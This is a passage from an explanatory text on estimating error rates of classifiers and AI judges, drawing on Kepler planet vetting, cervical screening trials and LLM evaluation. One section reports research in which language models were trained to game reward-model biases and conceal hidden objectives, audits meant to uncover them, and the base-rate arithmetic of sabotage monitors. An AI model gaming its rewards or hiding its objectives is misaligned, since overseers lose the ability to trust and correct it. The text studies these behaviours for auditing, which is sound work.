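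The human labels alone have a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 per item. The difference between the human and machine labels is −1 for 5% of items, +1 for 3% and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.08 − 0.02² = 0.0796. That is about half of 0.16, so with the machine labels, the 1,000 human labels give as precise an estimate as nearly 2,000 would alone. Adding more machine labels would hardly improve on this, because almost all of the remaining error comes from the human sample.

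| Method | Typical estimate | 95% margin, in points | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 machine labels alone | 22% | ±0.3 | none, as the bias remains |
| 1,000 human labels alone | 20% | ±2.5 | 1,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen estimator | 20% | ±2.1 | about 1,340 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 20% | ±1.8 | about 1,970 |
| The same, with the best weight | 20% | ±1.6 | about 2,340 |

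Using the machine labels alone gives by far the narrowest margin of error, but it is centred on the wrong number. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gains less precision than prediction-powered inference because it uses the human sample only to estimate the error rates, and not the number of positives in that sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also finds it the less efficient of the two for yes-or-no labels.

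The last row uses a refinement called PPI++, which starts from the human average and adds only part of the machine's information:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (machine average on the large set − machine average on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 gives the average of the human labels alone. The best value here is about 0.73. The weight matters most when the classifier is poor, because the original method can then do worse than the human labels alone. For a useless classifier, the best weight is close to zero.

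Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the original method on Galaxy Zoo 2. In each of 100 trials, they kept the volunteers' labels for a random set of galaxies, hid the rest, and estimated the share of galaxies with spiral arms. They needed 189 human labels to establish that this share is above 20% with a classifier's help, and 449 without it. When they treated the classifier's labels as true, the confidence interval did not contain the correct share.

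The volunteers' answers were the standard of correctness here. The method does not fix errors in the human labels, such as those caused by pathologists' tendency to grade tumours too low.

The classifier must also not have been trained on the labels used to correct it. It would probably fit those items unusually well, which would make its errors look smaller than they are. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) treats this separation as a condition for the method's validity. The separation is hard to maintain when no classifier exists yet, because the same scarce labels have to serve for both training and correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) splits the labels into, say, three parts, trains a classifier on two and measures its errors on the third, then repeats this until each part has been used to measure errors. On Galaxy Zoo 2 images, this gave narrower intervals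 than the human labels alone or a method that reserved a tenth of the labels for training.

### A random and current sample

The correction assumes that the classifier's errors in the human sample are typical of its errors elsewhere. Suppose staff in the example above label only items that the classifier flagged, because they already review those. Of 22,000 flagged items, 5,000 are false positives, so the average difference is −22.7 points. The corrected rate is 22 − 22.7, which is below zero. A negative rate is obviously wrong, but most badly chosen samples give a wrong rate that looks reasonable.

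A random sample can give items different chances of selection. In Kim's design, the investigator sets these chances in advance and weights each human label by one divided by the item's chance of selection, so an item with a 1 in 10 chance counts as ten items. Because the investigator knows the chances exactly, the estimate is correct on average even if the model linking machine ratings to human ratings is wrong.

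The sample also has to be current. If the share of items that the classifier wrongly flags rises from 5% to 10%, its uncorrected estimate rises from 22% to 27%. Last year's correction of −2 points lowers that only to 25%. A fresh random sample gives a correction of about −7 points and an estimate of 20%, even if nobody has noticed the change.

When fresh labels aren't available, the choice of method depends on what has changed since the old ones were collected. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen estimator stays unbiased if the true rate changes but the classifier's sensitivity and specificity do not. Prediction-powered inference with old labels can become biased in that case. Suppose people labelled a sample in which half the items were positive, and the classifier again has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. It would have classified 60% of that sample as positive, so the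 correction is −10 points. On new data with a true rate of 20%, it classifies 42% as positive, and the old correction lowers this to 32%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives 20%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues used labelled images from 2013 to correct a classifier's count of plankton in images that an underwater instrument took in 2014. The balance between plankton and other organic matter had changed between the years, so they used a version of their method that relies on the classifier's error rates within each class. This version extends the Rogan–Gladen idea to more than two classes. The resulting interval contained the count from the hand-labelled 2014 images, while the uncorrected count missed it.

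The plankton method still assumes that the classifier recognised plankton as well in 2014 as in 2013. Hand labels from 2014 could confirm this, but if they were a random sample, researchers could use prediction-powered inference, which does not need the assumption. Using old labels saves labelling work because researchers assume the classifier's accuracy is unchanged instead of measuring it again, but that same assumption failed when the specificity fell to 0.6.

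### Correcting the scores of AI judges

AI developers mostly want averages, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct or how often people prefer them to another model's. Lee and colleagues tested their correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They treated the votes as the truth, used 10% of them to estimate the error rates of GPT-4.1-mini as a judge, and corrected its verdicts on the other 90%. For all six models they examined, the correction brought the average error in the estimated win rate close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were about 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

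They also asked whether the same human labels would have given a better estimate without the judge. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges was accurate enough to beat the human labels alone, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another test of chat models, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. This comparison applies to the Rogan–Gladen estimator. PPI++ can fall back on the human average, so a weak judge does little harm to its estimate, and a judge that fails this test might still be worth using.

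Developers can decide how many human labels to collect before they start. Kim begins with n*, the number of ratings that a study would need if people did all the work, and R², the squared correlation between human and AI ratings. The same precision then takes

human ratings needed = n* × (1 − R²) / (1 − R² × n* / N)

where N is the number of AI ratings. If a study needs 200 human ratings and R² is 0.7, then 2,000 AI ratings bring the requirement down to 65. Unlimited AI ratings would bring it down to 60 and no further. R² itself has to come from an earlier pilot study, and if the pilot was too optimistic, the study will end up with too few human ratings.

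Collecting more of the human ratings where the judge is worse also reduces the total needed, but only slightly. Kim gives an example with two kinds of item, 500 of each, in which R² is 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. The most efficient plan uses 33 human ratings of the first kind and 61 of the second, for a total of 94, compared with about 101 under equal sampling. Across the cases Kim considers, the reduction never exceeds 13%. Simple random sampling is easier to get right and needs few extra ratings.

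*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) similarly recommends an R² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.6. At that level, adding the judge's labels is as useful as having about 1.5 times as many human labels. *The RAT* (2026), which evaluated systems that look up documents before answering, used a worse judge. It added GPT-4o-mini's verdicts to 200 human-labelled examples, but GPT-4o-mini passed so many wrong answers that its verdicts barely reduced the uncertainty.

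Comparing two models is harder because a judge can have different error rates for different models, for example if it rates its own answers too highly. If developers estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human labels on one model's answers and reuse them for other models, the comparison may be wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large the resulting error can be. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with a known answer key. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The table gives the estimated lead for Gemma when Mistral Large was the judge.

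| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the correction with shared error rates more than doubled the mistake. Youden's J for this judge was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ put the right model ahead, but its interval lies above the true lead.

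Fiedler recommends checking J separately for each model and being suspicious of any correction when J is low or differs between models. This check would have given ample warning in biology, but it would have helped less in mathematics, where the two models were practically tied and the judge's error rates did not clearly differ. Correcting with shared error rates still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points there, with an interval that excluded zero. A few dozen labels per model may be too few to detect a difference in error rates large enough to decide a close comparison.

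Researchers do reuse error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether reviewers of the same scientific paper had made similar points. The judge had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94 on a labelled set, and the researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, and the researchers call the assumption that the rates also hold for those pairs "plausible but untested".

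### The limit of twice the data

All these methods reduce the number of human labels by some factor. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that this factor is at most 2 when the judge is no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its task. The theorem has these conditions:

- The true score of each answer is 0 or 1, and so is the judge's score.
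- People score n answers drawn uniformly at random. The judge scores those and any number of others.
- The estimate is right on average whatever the judge's error rates, and uses only the two sets of scores, not the content of the questions or answers.
- The judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model scores 1.

Under these conditions, no method can get more out of n human labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge than 2n human labels would give alone.

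Suppose, for example, that a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge grades 90% of the answers correctly. The judge helps most if it fails all of the 10% of answers that are wrong. It must then also fail another 10% that are right, because it grades 10% of answers incorrectly. So it passes 80% of answers, all of them right, and fails 20%, half of them right. Without the judge's verdicts, the variance per answer is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With them, the variance is zero for the answers it passed and 0.25 for those it failed, which averages to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Each human label used with the judge's verdicts is therefore worth 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8 labels used without them.

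The general argument has two steps. Dorner and colleagues first show that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method that meets the conditions. The gain is therefore at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the true scores and the judge's scores. Next they bound ρ². Write b for the model's true score and r for the chance that an answer is right once the judge's verdict is known. The variance that remains is the average of r(1 − r). Somebody who guessed at random with those odds would be wrong with probability 2r(1 − r), and this can't average less than 1 − b if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model. So

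1 − ρ² ≥ ((1 − b) / 2) / (b(1 − b)) = 1 / (2b)

and the gain is at most 2b, which is never more than 2. For b = 0.9 this gives the 1.8 of the example.

The near-doubling in the earlier example with 1,000 human labels is unrelated to this limit. The last condition did not hold there, because the classifier agreed with the truth on 92% of items while the true rate was 20% (or 80% for negatives). The best weight could therefore raise the gain to 2.3.

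If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the limit on the gain rises in proportion, to 4 if it makes half as many and 20 if it makes a tenth as many. Actual gains can be much smaller. Dorner and colleagues computed the best possible gain on a set of multiple-choice exams, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges. It stayed below 2, often well below, except when the judges assessed the far weaker Llama 2 7B.

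The limit matters most when developers have a new model that is better than any available judge. In the worst case, the model correctly answers everything the judge would, and more. If the questions are yes-or-no and the judge marks answers against its own, it passes all of the model's wrong answers, because it would have made the same mistakes, and fails the model only when the model is right. The judge's raw scores therefore rank such models in reverse order, since the best model disagrees with the judge most often. Even a perfect correction makes each human label worth at most 1.125 labels.

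The result is discouraging because scalable oversight is supposed to help with exactly these models, but there are ways around it. It compares how well the judge judges with how well the model performs, and some work is much easier to check than to do. For example, a program can check formal proofs without being able to find them. The result also depends on how the answers to label are chosen. In the example with the 90% model, labelling only the answers that the judge failed would make each human label nine times as valuable, because those are the only answers in doubt. This works only if the judge never passes a wrong answer, and people can only find that out by labelling some of the answers it passed. When Dorner and colleagues analysed each exam subject separately, gains above 2 remained rare.

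But the limit can also apply to judges that are stronger than the model. Dorner and colleagues include safety tests, in which a safe response scores 1. If a model responds safely 99.5% of the time, a judge that agrees with people on 99% of responses falls under the limit, however capable it is in general. This is because the model fails so rarely that the judge's mistakes outnumber the unsafe responses.

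Adding more model judges is also a poor substitute for human labels, because the mistakes they share don't average out. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label three sets of language questions that many people had already answered. The models' combined answers matched the spread of human opinion about as closely as labels from two to four randomly chosen people would. Even an unlimited number of judges, if they shared mistakes to the same degree, would do no better than about four people.

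### Averages and individual errors

Even a perfect correction of the average leaves the individual labels unchanged. In the example with 100,000 items, the classifier wrongly flagged 5,000 and missed 3,000. The 1,000 human labels reveal about 80 of these errors and correct the overall rate, but about 7,920 remain unidentified in the data. An astronomer who wants only the share of spiral galaxies can accept these errors, but a corrected rate does not help a patient whose cancer the classifier missed. Similarly, a developer who trains a model on an AI judge's scores uses them one answer at a time, so correcting the average does not improve the training.

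Corrected averages can also hide errors in small groups. If a classifier flags too many items from one hospital and too few from another, the errors may cancel in the overall rate. Correcting each hospital's rate separately requires a random sample from each, and the margin of error for a hospital with 50 labels will be wide. Very rare items are as much a problem here as in agreement studies, because a random sample may contain none of them.

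## Tests with planted answers

When real examples are very rare, testers can make their own. In a planted-answer test, they create items whose right answer they know, run them through the classifier in the usual way, and count its mistakes. This can also reveal mistakes that people and the classifier share.

Astronomers used this method with unusual thoroughness on data from Kepler, a NASA space telescope that recorded the brightness of about 200,000 stars from 2009 to 2013. A planet that passes in front of its star blocks a little of the light, causing a dip in brightness called a transit. Software searched each star's record for dips at regular intervals and reported any series of three or more whose combined signal was strong enough. The final search produced 32,534 signals, most of which did not come from planets.

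Some false signals came from pairs of stars that eclipse each other, or from spots on a rotating star. The telescope caused many others. Faint electronic patterns drifted across its detectors as their temperature changed, often returning every 372 days, the time Kepler took to orbit the Sun. Cosmic rays also caused dips, and three unrelated dips were sometimes evenly spaced by chance. A planet like Earth would be hard to tell from this noise, because it too would produce only a few faint dips about a year apart.

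### From human vetters to the Robovetter

For the early Kepler catalogues, a team of scientists looked at plots of the signals and decided which could be planets. Coughlin, Mullally and colleagues (2015), in *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VII*, explain why the mission stopped doing this. The scientists were well trained, but they did not always agree, and one person might judge the same signal differently depending on the time of day, their mood or the signals they had just seen. By then a single search produced about 20,000 signals, often too many for the team to inspect.

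Their replacement, the Robovetter, is a program made mostly of written rules, which its makers modelled on the vetters' procedure. It measures properties of each signal and compares them with thresholds to check whether the dip is shaped like a transit, whether there is a second, shallower dip, as when two stars take turns eclipsing each other, and whether the target star dimmed or a neighbour did. The program usually rejects a signal that fails even one test, and it records the reason. The mission also had a learned classifier, the autovetter, fitted to labels from earlier catalogues, and the two programs agreed on about 97% of signals. The Robovetter works quite differently from Zoobot, but planted answers can test either kind of program.

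In the 2015 test, the Robovetter accepted 34,210 of 35,917 planted planets, or 95%. It accepted 116 of the 118 that were similar to Earth in size and in the starlight they receive. Coughlin and colleagues point out that a program that accepted every signal would score 100%, and they had not yet fully measured how many false signals the Robovetter accepted. When they inspected small, temperate candidates in the real catalogue by eye, they marked seven as probably false.

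Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues (2017), in *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII*, measured both kinds of error and argued that this required full automation. An error rate from planted signals applies to the real catalogue only if the same judge assesses both by the same standard. People would have had to vet about 74,000 planted signals along with the real ones without becoming stricter or more lenient, and start again whenever the team changed a rule. The astronomers also needed separate error rates for strong and weak signals at short and long periods, whereas a small blind test of human vetters can give only a rough overall rate.

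### Planted planets and planted false alarms

In *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV*, Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2020) describe planting the signal of one artificial planet in the data of each of 146,295 stars. They added the dips in brightness to the pixel data before most of the processing, so that the planted signals went through the same later steps as real ones, including any that might distort them. They made many signals too weak to detect, to find out where detection begins to fail.

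The search recovered 45,281 of the planted planets, or 31%. This percentage is not very informative about Kepler, because the team could have raised it by planting fewer faint planets. The recovery rate at a given signal strength and orbital period is more useful, and for strong signals it was typically 90–95%.

Completeness, the astronomers' version of sensitivity, is the share of real planets that end up in the catalogue. The search must first find a planet, and the Robovetter must then accept it. Thompson and colleagues' completeness figures cover only the second step. The Robovetter accepted 85.2% of the planted planets that the search had found.

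Planting false alarms was harder because nobody had a full model of what could go wrong in the telescope, so the team altered real recordings to remove the planets' signals while keeping much of the noise.

One method turned each star's brightness record upside down. Transits became brief rises, which the search ignored, while the drifting electronic patterns looked much the same when inverted. The other method rearranged the data by year, putting the fourth year first, then the third, second and first. A planet's transits no longer came at regular intervals, but unrelated dips could still be evenly spaced by chance. The inverted data reproduced the surplus of false signals with periods near 372 days, and the scrambled data reproduced the broader surplus at long periods.

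The team then removed signals from stars with known planet candidates or eclipsing companions, because an upside-down transit is easy to reject and including such cases would have made the Robovetter seem better than it was. Of the 28,735 planted false alarms that remained, the Robovetter accepted 119 and rejected 99.6%, which Thompson and colleagues call its effectiveness.

### From error rates to reliability

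Users of the catalogue need to know its reliability, the share of accepted signals that are real. Thompson and colleagues calculate it with this formula, in which E is the effectiveness:

reliability = 1 − (rejected signals / accepted signals) × (1 − E) / E

Suppose the Robovetter accepts 100 signals, rejects 5,000 and has an effectiveness of 99%, meaning it rejects 99% of false alarms. If the 5,000 rejected signals are that 99%, there were about 5,051 false alarms. About 51 of them got through, so only 49 of the 100 accepted signals are real. If it had rejected only 100 signals, about one false alarm would have got through, and the list of accepted signals would be 99% reliable. The formula treats every rejected signal as a false alarm, which makes little difference when the Robovetter rejects far fewer planets than false alarms.

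The table shows the reliability for two ratios of rejected to accepted signals, about 7 to 1 for the whole catalogue and about 50 to 1 for weak signals at long periods.

| Effectiveness | Reliability at 7 to 1 | Reliability at 50 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 86% | −2% |
| 98.5% | 89% | 24% |
| 99% | 93% | 49% |
| 99.5% | 96% | 75% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A negative reliability would mean that the Robovetter accepted more false alarms than it accepted signals in total, which is impossible. Like an impossible result from the Rogan–Gladen estimator, it shows that an assumption is wrong. Most likely, the planted false alarms are harder to reject than the real ones.

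For orbital periods under 100 days, the 2017 catalogue was more than 85% complete and more than 98% reliable. For weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days around Sun-like stars, a group that would include a planet like Earth, the catalogue was 76.7% complete and 50.5% reliable. About half of those candidates were noise, even though the Robovetter had rejected 98.9% of the planted false alarms of that kind.

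Users who wanted a cleaner list could keep only the signals with high scores. A signal's score is the share of 10,000 runs in which the Robovetter accepts it, with the measurements varied within their likely errors each time. Among the weak, long-period signals, keeping only those with scores above 0.6 raised reliability to 85% but lowered completeness to just over 50%. The score is not the probability that a signal is real, though. Kepler-62f, a planet other astronomers had already confirmed, scored 0, and some planted false alarms scored above 0.9.

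### How far to trust the planted false alarms

The reliability estimate depends heavily on which planted false alarms are used. For weak, long-period signals around all types of star, the Robovetter rejected 98.5% of the inverted false alarms and 99.1% of the scrambled ones. The estimated reliability was 24% using the inverted data alone and 51% using the scrambled data alone. Thompson and colleagues got 37% by combining the two sets, and they think the true reliability lies between the two extremes.

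The team had also tuned the Robovetter's thresholds on the same planted signals it used to measure performance. With so many planted signals, this overlap probably matters little for the catalogue as a whole. But the estimate of 37% depends on just the roughly 55 of 4,544 planted false alarms that got through. If ten more had got through, the estimate would have been about 25%. The team later made two more scrambled versions of the data, too late for this analysis, which could serve as a fresh test.

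Astronomers want the error rates mainly to work out how common planets are. In *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates*, Bryson, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) estimated how many planets per star have a size and orbital period within 20% of Earth's. For stars like the Sun or somewhat cooler, they got 0.034 when they corrected only for missed planets and 0.015 when they also corrected for false ones. About half of this drop came from the correction based on planted false alarms, and the rest came from a separate estimate of signals from eclipsing stars.

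A later test is good evidence that the correction works. Bryson, Coughlin and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability Correction is Key for Robust Kepler Occurrence Rates*, made four catalogues from the same signals with stricter or looser thresholds. Since the number of planets in the sky doesn't depend on the thresholds, all four should give the same planet rates. Some of the rates differed more than threefold before the reliability correction, but they agreed well within their margins of error after it. That agreement would have been unlikely if the planted false alarms had been very different from the real ones, but the test can't rule out a kind of false alarm that gets through equally often at every threshold, because it would raise all four rates together.

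### A human check of rejected signals

Planted planets show how often the Robovetter rejects a real planet, but not which of the rejected signals are real. In *Rescuing Unrecognized Exoplanet Candidates in Kepler Data*, Bryson, Flynn and colleagues (2021) looked for some of these by eye. Of 25,978 signals that the mission had set aside, they examined 306 that had narrowly missed selection or would have passed with other thresholds. Six passed as real transits or eclipses. The researchers concluded that one was a companion star and that the other five were as likely to be planets as catalogue candidates of similar size and period.

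The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases, so the rate of six in 306, about 2%, doesn't apply to all 25,978 signals. Their check gave astronomers specific objects to study, including a possible second planet around a star that already had one candidate. It also confirmed on real data that some plausible planets had been lost.

The human vetters took a planted-answer test too. A colleague picked 31 signals from the planted planets and false alarms and removed anything that would identify their source. The vetters graded seven as good, of which five were planted planets and two were false alarms. One of the false alarms came from a star whose sudden flares looked like transits when the record was turned upside down. The paper gives the accuracy as 5 out of 6, or 83%, but by its own count it is 5 out of 7, or 71%. With only seven signals, the true figure could be from about 30% to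 95%.

### Errors planted for AI critics

AI developers use planted errors to test critics, which are models that look for mistakes in another model's work. An early example is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in a review (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). To score a critique, an evaluator only had to check whether it mentioned the inserted bug, which is far easier than working out whether a piece of code contains any bugs.

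CriticGPT caught about 85% of the inserted bugs, while people paid to review the code caught about 25%. CriticGPT had been trained partly on bugs that contractors inserted in the same way, so its advantage may have been larger here than on ordinary code. The researchers therefore also tested it on mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own. Evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of these cases. This preference rate can't be compared directly with the detection rates, but it shows that the critic was also useful on natural errors.

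These natural errors were not a fair sample either, because an earlier reviewer had noticed all of them. The sample would lack errors that people tend to overlook, which are the ones a critic would be most useful for finding. The researchers also ran their critics on ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, and found hundreds of errors. This test resembles the human check of Kepler's rejected signals, with the roles of person and machine reversed. The result proves that people had missed real errors, but it does not show how many remain.

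Critics also report bugs that don't exist. Measuring how often is harder than measuring the Robovetter's false alarms, because it requires code known to be free of bugs. Kepler's astronomers could remove the planets from their data by turning it upside down, but ordinary code may contain bugs nobody has found, so a complaint about it could be right. In the OpenAI study, people had to judge whether the reported problems were real. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

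The Kepler arithmetic also applies to AI monitors. Suppose a monitor reads a million transcripts, of which 100 contain sabotage. If it catches 85 of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, staff will receive about 1,085 alarms, and only about 8% of them will be true. If half the transcripts in a test set contained planted sabotage, more than 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be true. Developers can plant as many rare failures as they like to measure sensitivity, but they need the real mix of cases to work out what share of alarms will be true.

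### Audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers can also plant a flaw in a whole model and see whether auditors find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it had been taught that reward models rate highly, even when users would not want it. They first trained it on invented documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit many of these biases and to hide this. The model also exploited some biases that it had only seen described in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just a set of specific behaviours.

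Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had access to its internal workings and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send it messages and read the replies, and did not find it.

This shows that an audit can uncover a flaw that a model conceals, which was not obvious beforehand. But the training data contained documents describing the biases that the model exploited, and a team could find these documents by searching for the right words. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training would probably not come with such documents. Four teams and one model are also too few to estimate a success rate.

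AI auditors can repeat the exercise many more times. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to an AI agent, which identified the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. Both figures come from a single planted flaw, so they show how much results vary between attempts, but not how well the agents would do on other flaws.

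*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, consisting of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as deferring to users too readily or secretly opposing AI regulation. The researchers trained the models not to admit to these behaviours when asked, then had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. The most helpful tools used other models to write varied prompts. Some tools produced good evidence when tested by themselves but did not help the agent, so those tests were a poor guide to a tool's value in an audit.

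The researchers planted each behaviour in several ways, and the method greatly affected how hard the models were to audit. Models that learned a behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from examples of the behaviour, and more thorough training in concealment made audits harder. An auditor's success rate therefore depends partly on how the testers planted the flaws. Similarly, the estimated reliability of Kepler's long-period candidates was 24% or 51% depending on how the astronomers made the false alarms. Nobody knows which planting method produces flaws most like natural ones.

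Planted cases also measure only the failures that someone thought to plant. Kepler's artificial planets all had circular orbits and transited at regular intervals, but a real planet's transits can come early or late because another planet pulls on it. The Robovetter rejected Kepler-283c, a confirmed planet, because its transits did not line up when the software overlaid them, and the combined dip looked V-shaped, like an eclipse by another star. Bryson and colleagues (2019) warn that the Robovetter may make errors on real transits that it did not make on planted ones. They also warn that any false alarms missing from the inverted and scrambled data would make the catalogue seem more reliable than it is.

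Astronomers could look for such gaps by running the Robovetter on planets that other evidence had confirmed. It rejected 44 of 2,279, or about 2%, and the individual cases revealed faults such as the one that affected Kepler-283c. Confirmed planets tend to have stronger signals than doubtful candidates, so this rate understates how often the Robovetter rejects real planets among the catalogue's weakest signals. AI auditors have no comparable list of hidden flaws that arose naturally and were later confirmed.

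## Trials and registry studies of patient outcomes

Agreement studies and planted-answer tests do not follow patients after the classifier has given its answers, so a hospital can't learn from them whether more women will have a cancer missed. Researchers have studied patient outcomes in two ways. In a randomised trial, they assign patients by chance to the old or the new method, so the groups otherwise differ only by luck. In a registry study, they link the records of people already screened to later cancer diagnoses. Registry studies cover more people at lower cost, but clinics that chose the new method may differ from the rest in other ways.

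### Automated cervical smears

Cervical screening was the first large programme to automate part of its visual work. For the ThinPrep Imaging System, which came into use in the early 2000s, the laboratory must suspend the cells in liquid, filter them onto a slide in a thin, even layer and stain them. The system picks 22 fields of view, and a microscope with a motorised stage moves to each in turn for the cytotechnologist (the technician who reads smears) to examine. The cytotechnologist can report the slide as negative if all 22 look normal, but screens the whole slide by hand if any looks suspicious.

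A hospital laboratory in Pittsburgh introduced the system in December 2004. *Introduction of the Thin Prep Imaging System™ (TIS)* (Chivukula, Saad and colleagues, 2007) reports that the laboratory's 17 cytotechnologists each manually re-screened 200 slides that had come out negative with the machine. Four of the 3,400 slides had low-grade changes, and none had high-grade ones. The paper gives the miss rate as 0.012%, but 4 in 3,400 is 0.12%.

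Re-screening was a sensible way to train staff and catch a badly faulty machine, but the sample was too small to reliably detect a moderate loss of sensitivity. Even if 1 in 1,100 negative smears had contained high-grade changes, a sample of 3,400 would have had about a 5% chance of including none. The laboratory passed about 88,000 smears as negative that year, so at that rate it could have missed nearly 80 high-grade cases, compared with the 714 it reported.

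The laboratory also compared its first year using the machine with the year before. The share of smears reported as high-grade rose from 0.60% to 0.68%, more than chance would usually produce. Among women whose smears looked high-grade or possibly high-grade, biopsies confirmed serious precancerous changes in 277 in the earlier year (2.9 per 1,000 smears) and 320 in the later one (3.1 per 1,000), a difference in rates that could easily be due to chance. In each year, about 30% of these women had no biopsy.

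### The MAVARIC trial

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) reports a much stronger test, a randomised trial in Greater Manchester with slides from 72,837 women. Staff read about a third of the slides by hand only. They read the other 48,271 twice, once by hand and once with a machine choosing the fields of view. The machine was either the ThinPrep system or its rival FocalPoint, which selects 10 fields. The manual readers did not know which slides would also get an assisted reading.

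When the two readings differed, the worse result determined the woman's care. High-grade results led to a closer examination of the cervix and, where needed, a biopsy. Women with low-grade results had this examination if they also tested positive for human papillomavirus, the cause of most cervical cancers. The main outcome was the number of biopsy-confirmed precancerous changes serious enough to treat.

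Women with two negative readings had no further examination, so nobody knows how many lesions both methods missed, or the true sensitivity of either. But the trial could still compare them, because the unknown total cancels out of the ratio. Both readings caught 573 lesions, manual reading alone caught another 83, and assisted reading alone caught another 31. Therefore

relative sensitivity = (573 + 31) / (573 + 83) = 604 / 656 = 0.92

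The journal article *Automation-assisted versus manual reading of cervical cytology (MAVARIC)* gives a 95% interval of 0.89 to 0.95. The full report's summary gives the lower limit as 0.85, which does not fit these counts. If manual reading catches 79% of lesions, as an earlier estimate suggests, assisted reading catches about 73%. The researchers had decided in advance that a loss of 5 percentage points or more would be too much.

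The researchers then re-examined slides on which assisted reading had missed an abnormality. In about a quarter of them, the machine had selected only fields with nothing abnormal in them. In most, the machine had shown the abnormal cells and the person had overlooked them. An earlier review by other researchers had found that the person overlooked cells the machine had shown in 31 of 37 missed cases.

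Kitchener and colleagues suggest several reasons. Some of the abnormal cells lay at the edge of a field. A person moving across a whole slide sees such cells more than once because the fields overlap, but the machine's fields do not overlap in this way. Several staff also found assisted reading more monotonous, which may have made them less alert. Inexperience with the machines is a less likely explanation, because disagreements between the two readings were equally common throughout the three years.

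FocalPoint could also work without a reader, and it labelled 22% of slides as needing no human review. Staff read these slides anyway, so the trial could check the labels. Leaving the slides unread would have missed 3.1% of the serious lesions that the trial detected, or less than 1% if the laboratory had used the option only for routine screening samples. The system was therefore reliable when it worked alone on the slides it rated safest. Readers whose attention it directed did worse than readers working without it, so keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee the sensitivity of unaided reading.

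Staff could read 60–80% more slides a day with assisted reading, but the cost per lesion found was almost the same. A model of 10,000 women over their lifetimes predicted 72 cancers and 13 deaths with assisted reading, compared with 69 and 12 with manual reading. The researchers advised against adopting assisted reading for primary screening.

Other studies reached more favourable conclusions using weaker outcome measures. A Scottish evaluation, which Kitchener and colleagues discuss, randomly assigned about 110,000 samples to manual reading or the ThinPrep system. Staff reported high-grade changes in 1.38% of samples with manual reading and 1.45% with ThinPrep. However, the evaluation counted abnormal smear results rather than biopsy findings, and two methods can flag the same number of smears but differ in how many of the flagged women have a lesion.

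In *Comparison of the Diagnostic Utility of Manual Screening and the ThinPrep Imaging* (Özcan, Kımıloğlu and colleagues, 2020), assisted reading had a sensitivity of 80%, compared with 62.5% for manual reading. A single inexperienced doctor did all these readings, and the reference standard was another doctor's opinion of the smears that had been flagged at some point. The machine may well help a beginner more than an experienced cytotechnologist, but this study is too small and indirect to outweigh MAVARIC. A stronger reason to doubt MAVARIC is that it took place in only one laboratory.

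### Computer-aided detection in US mammography

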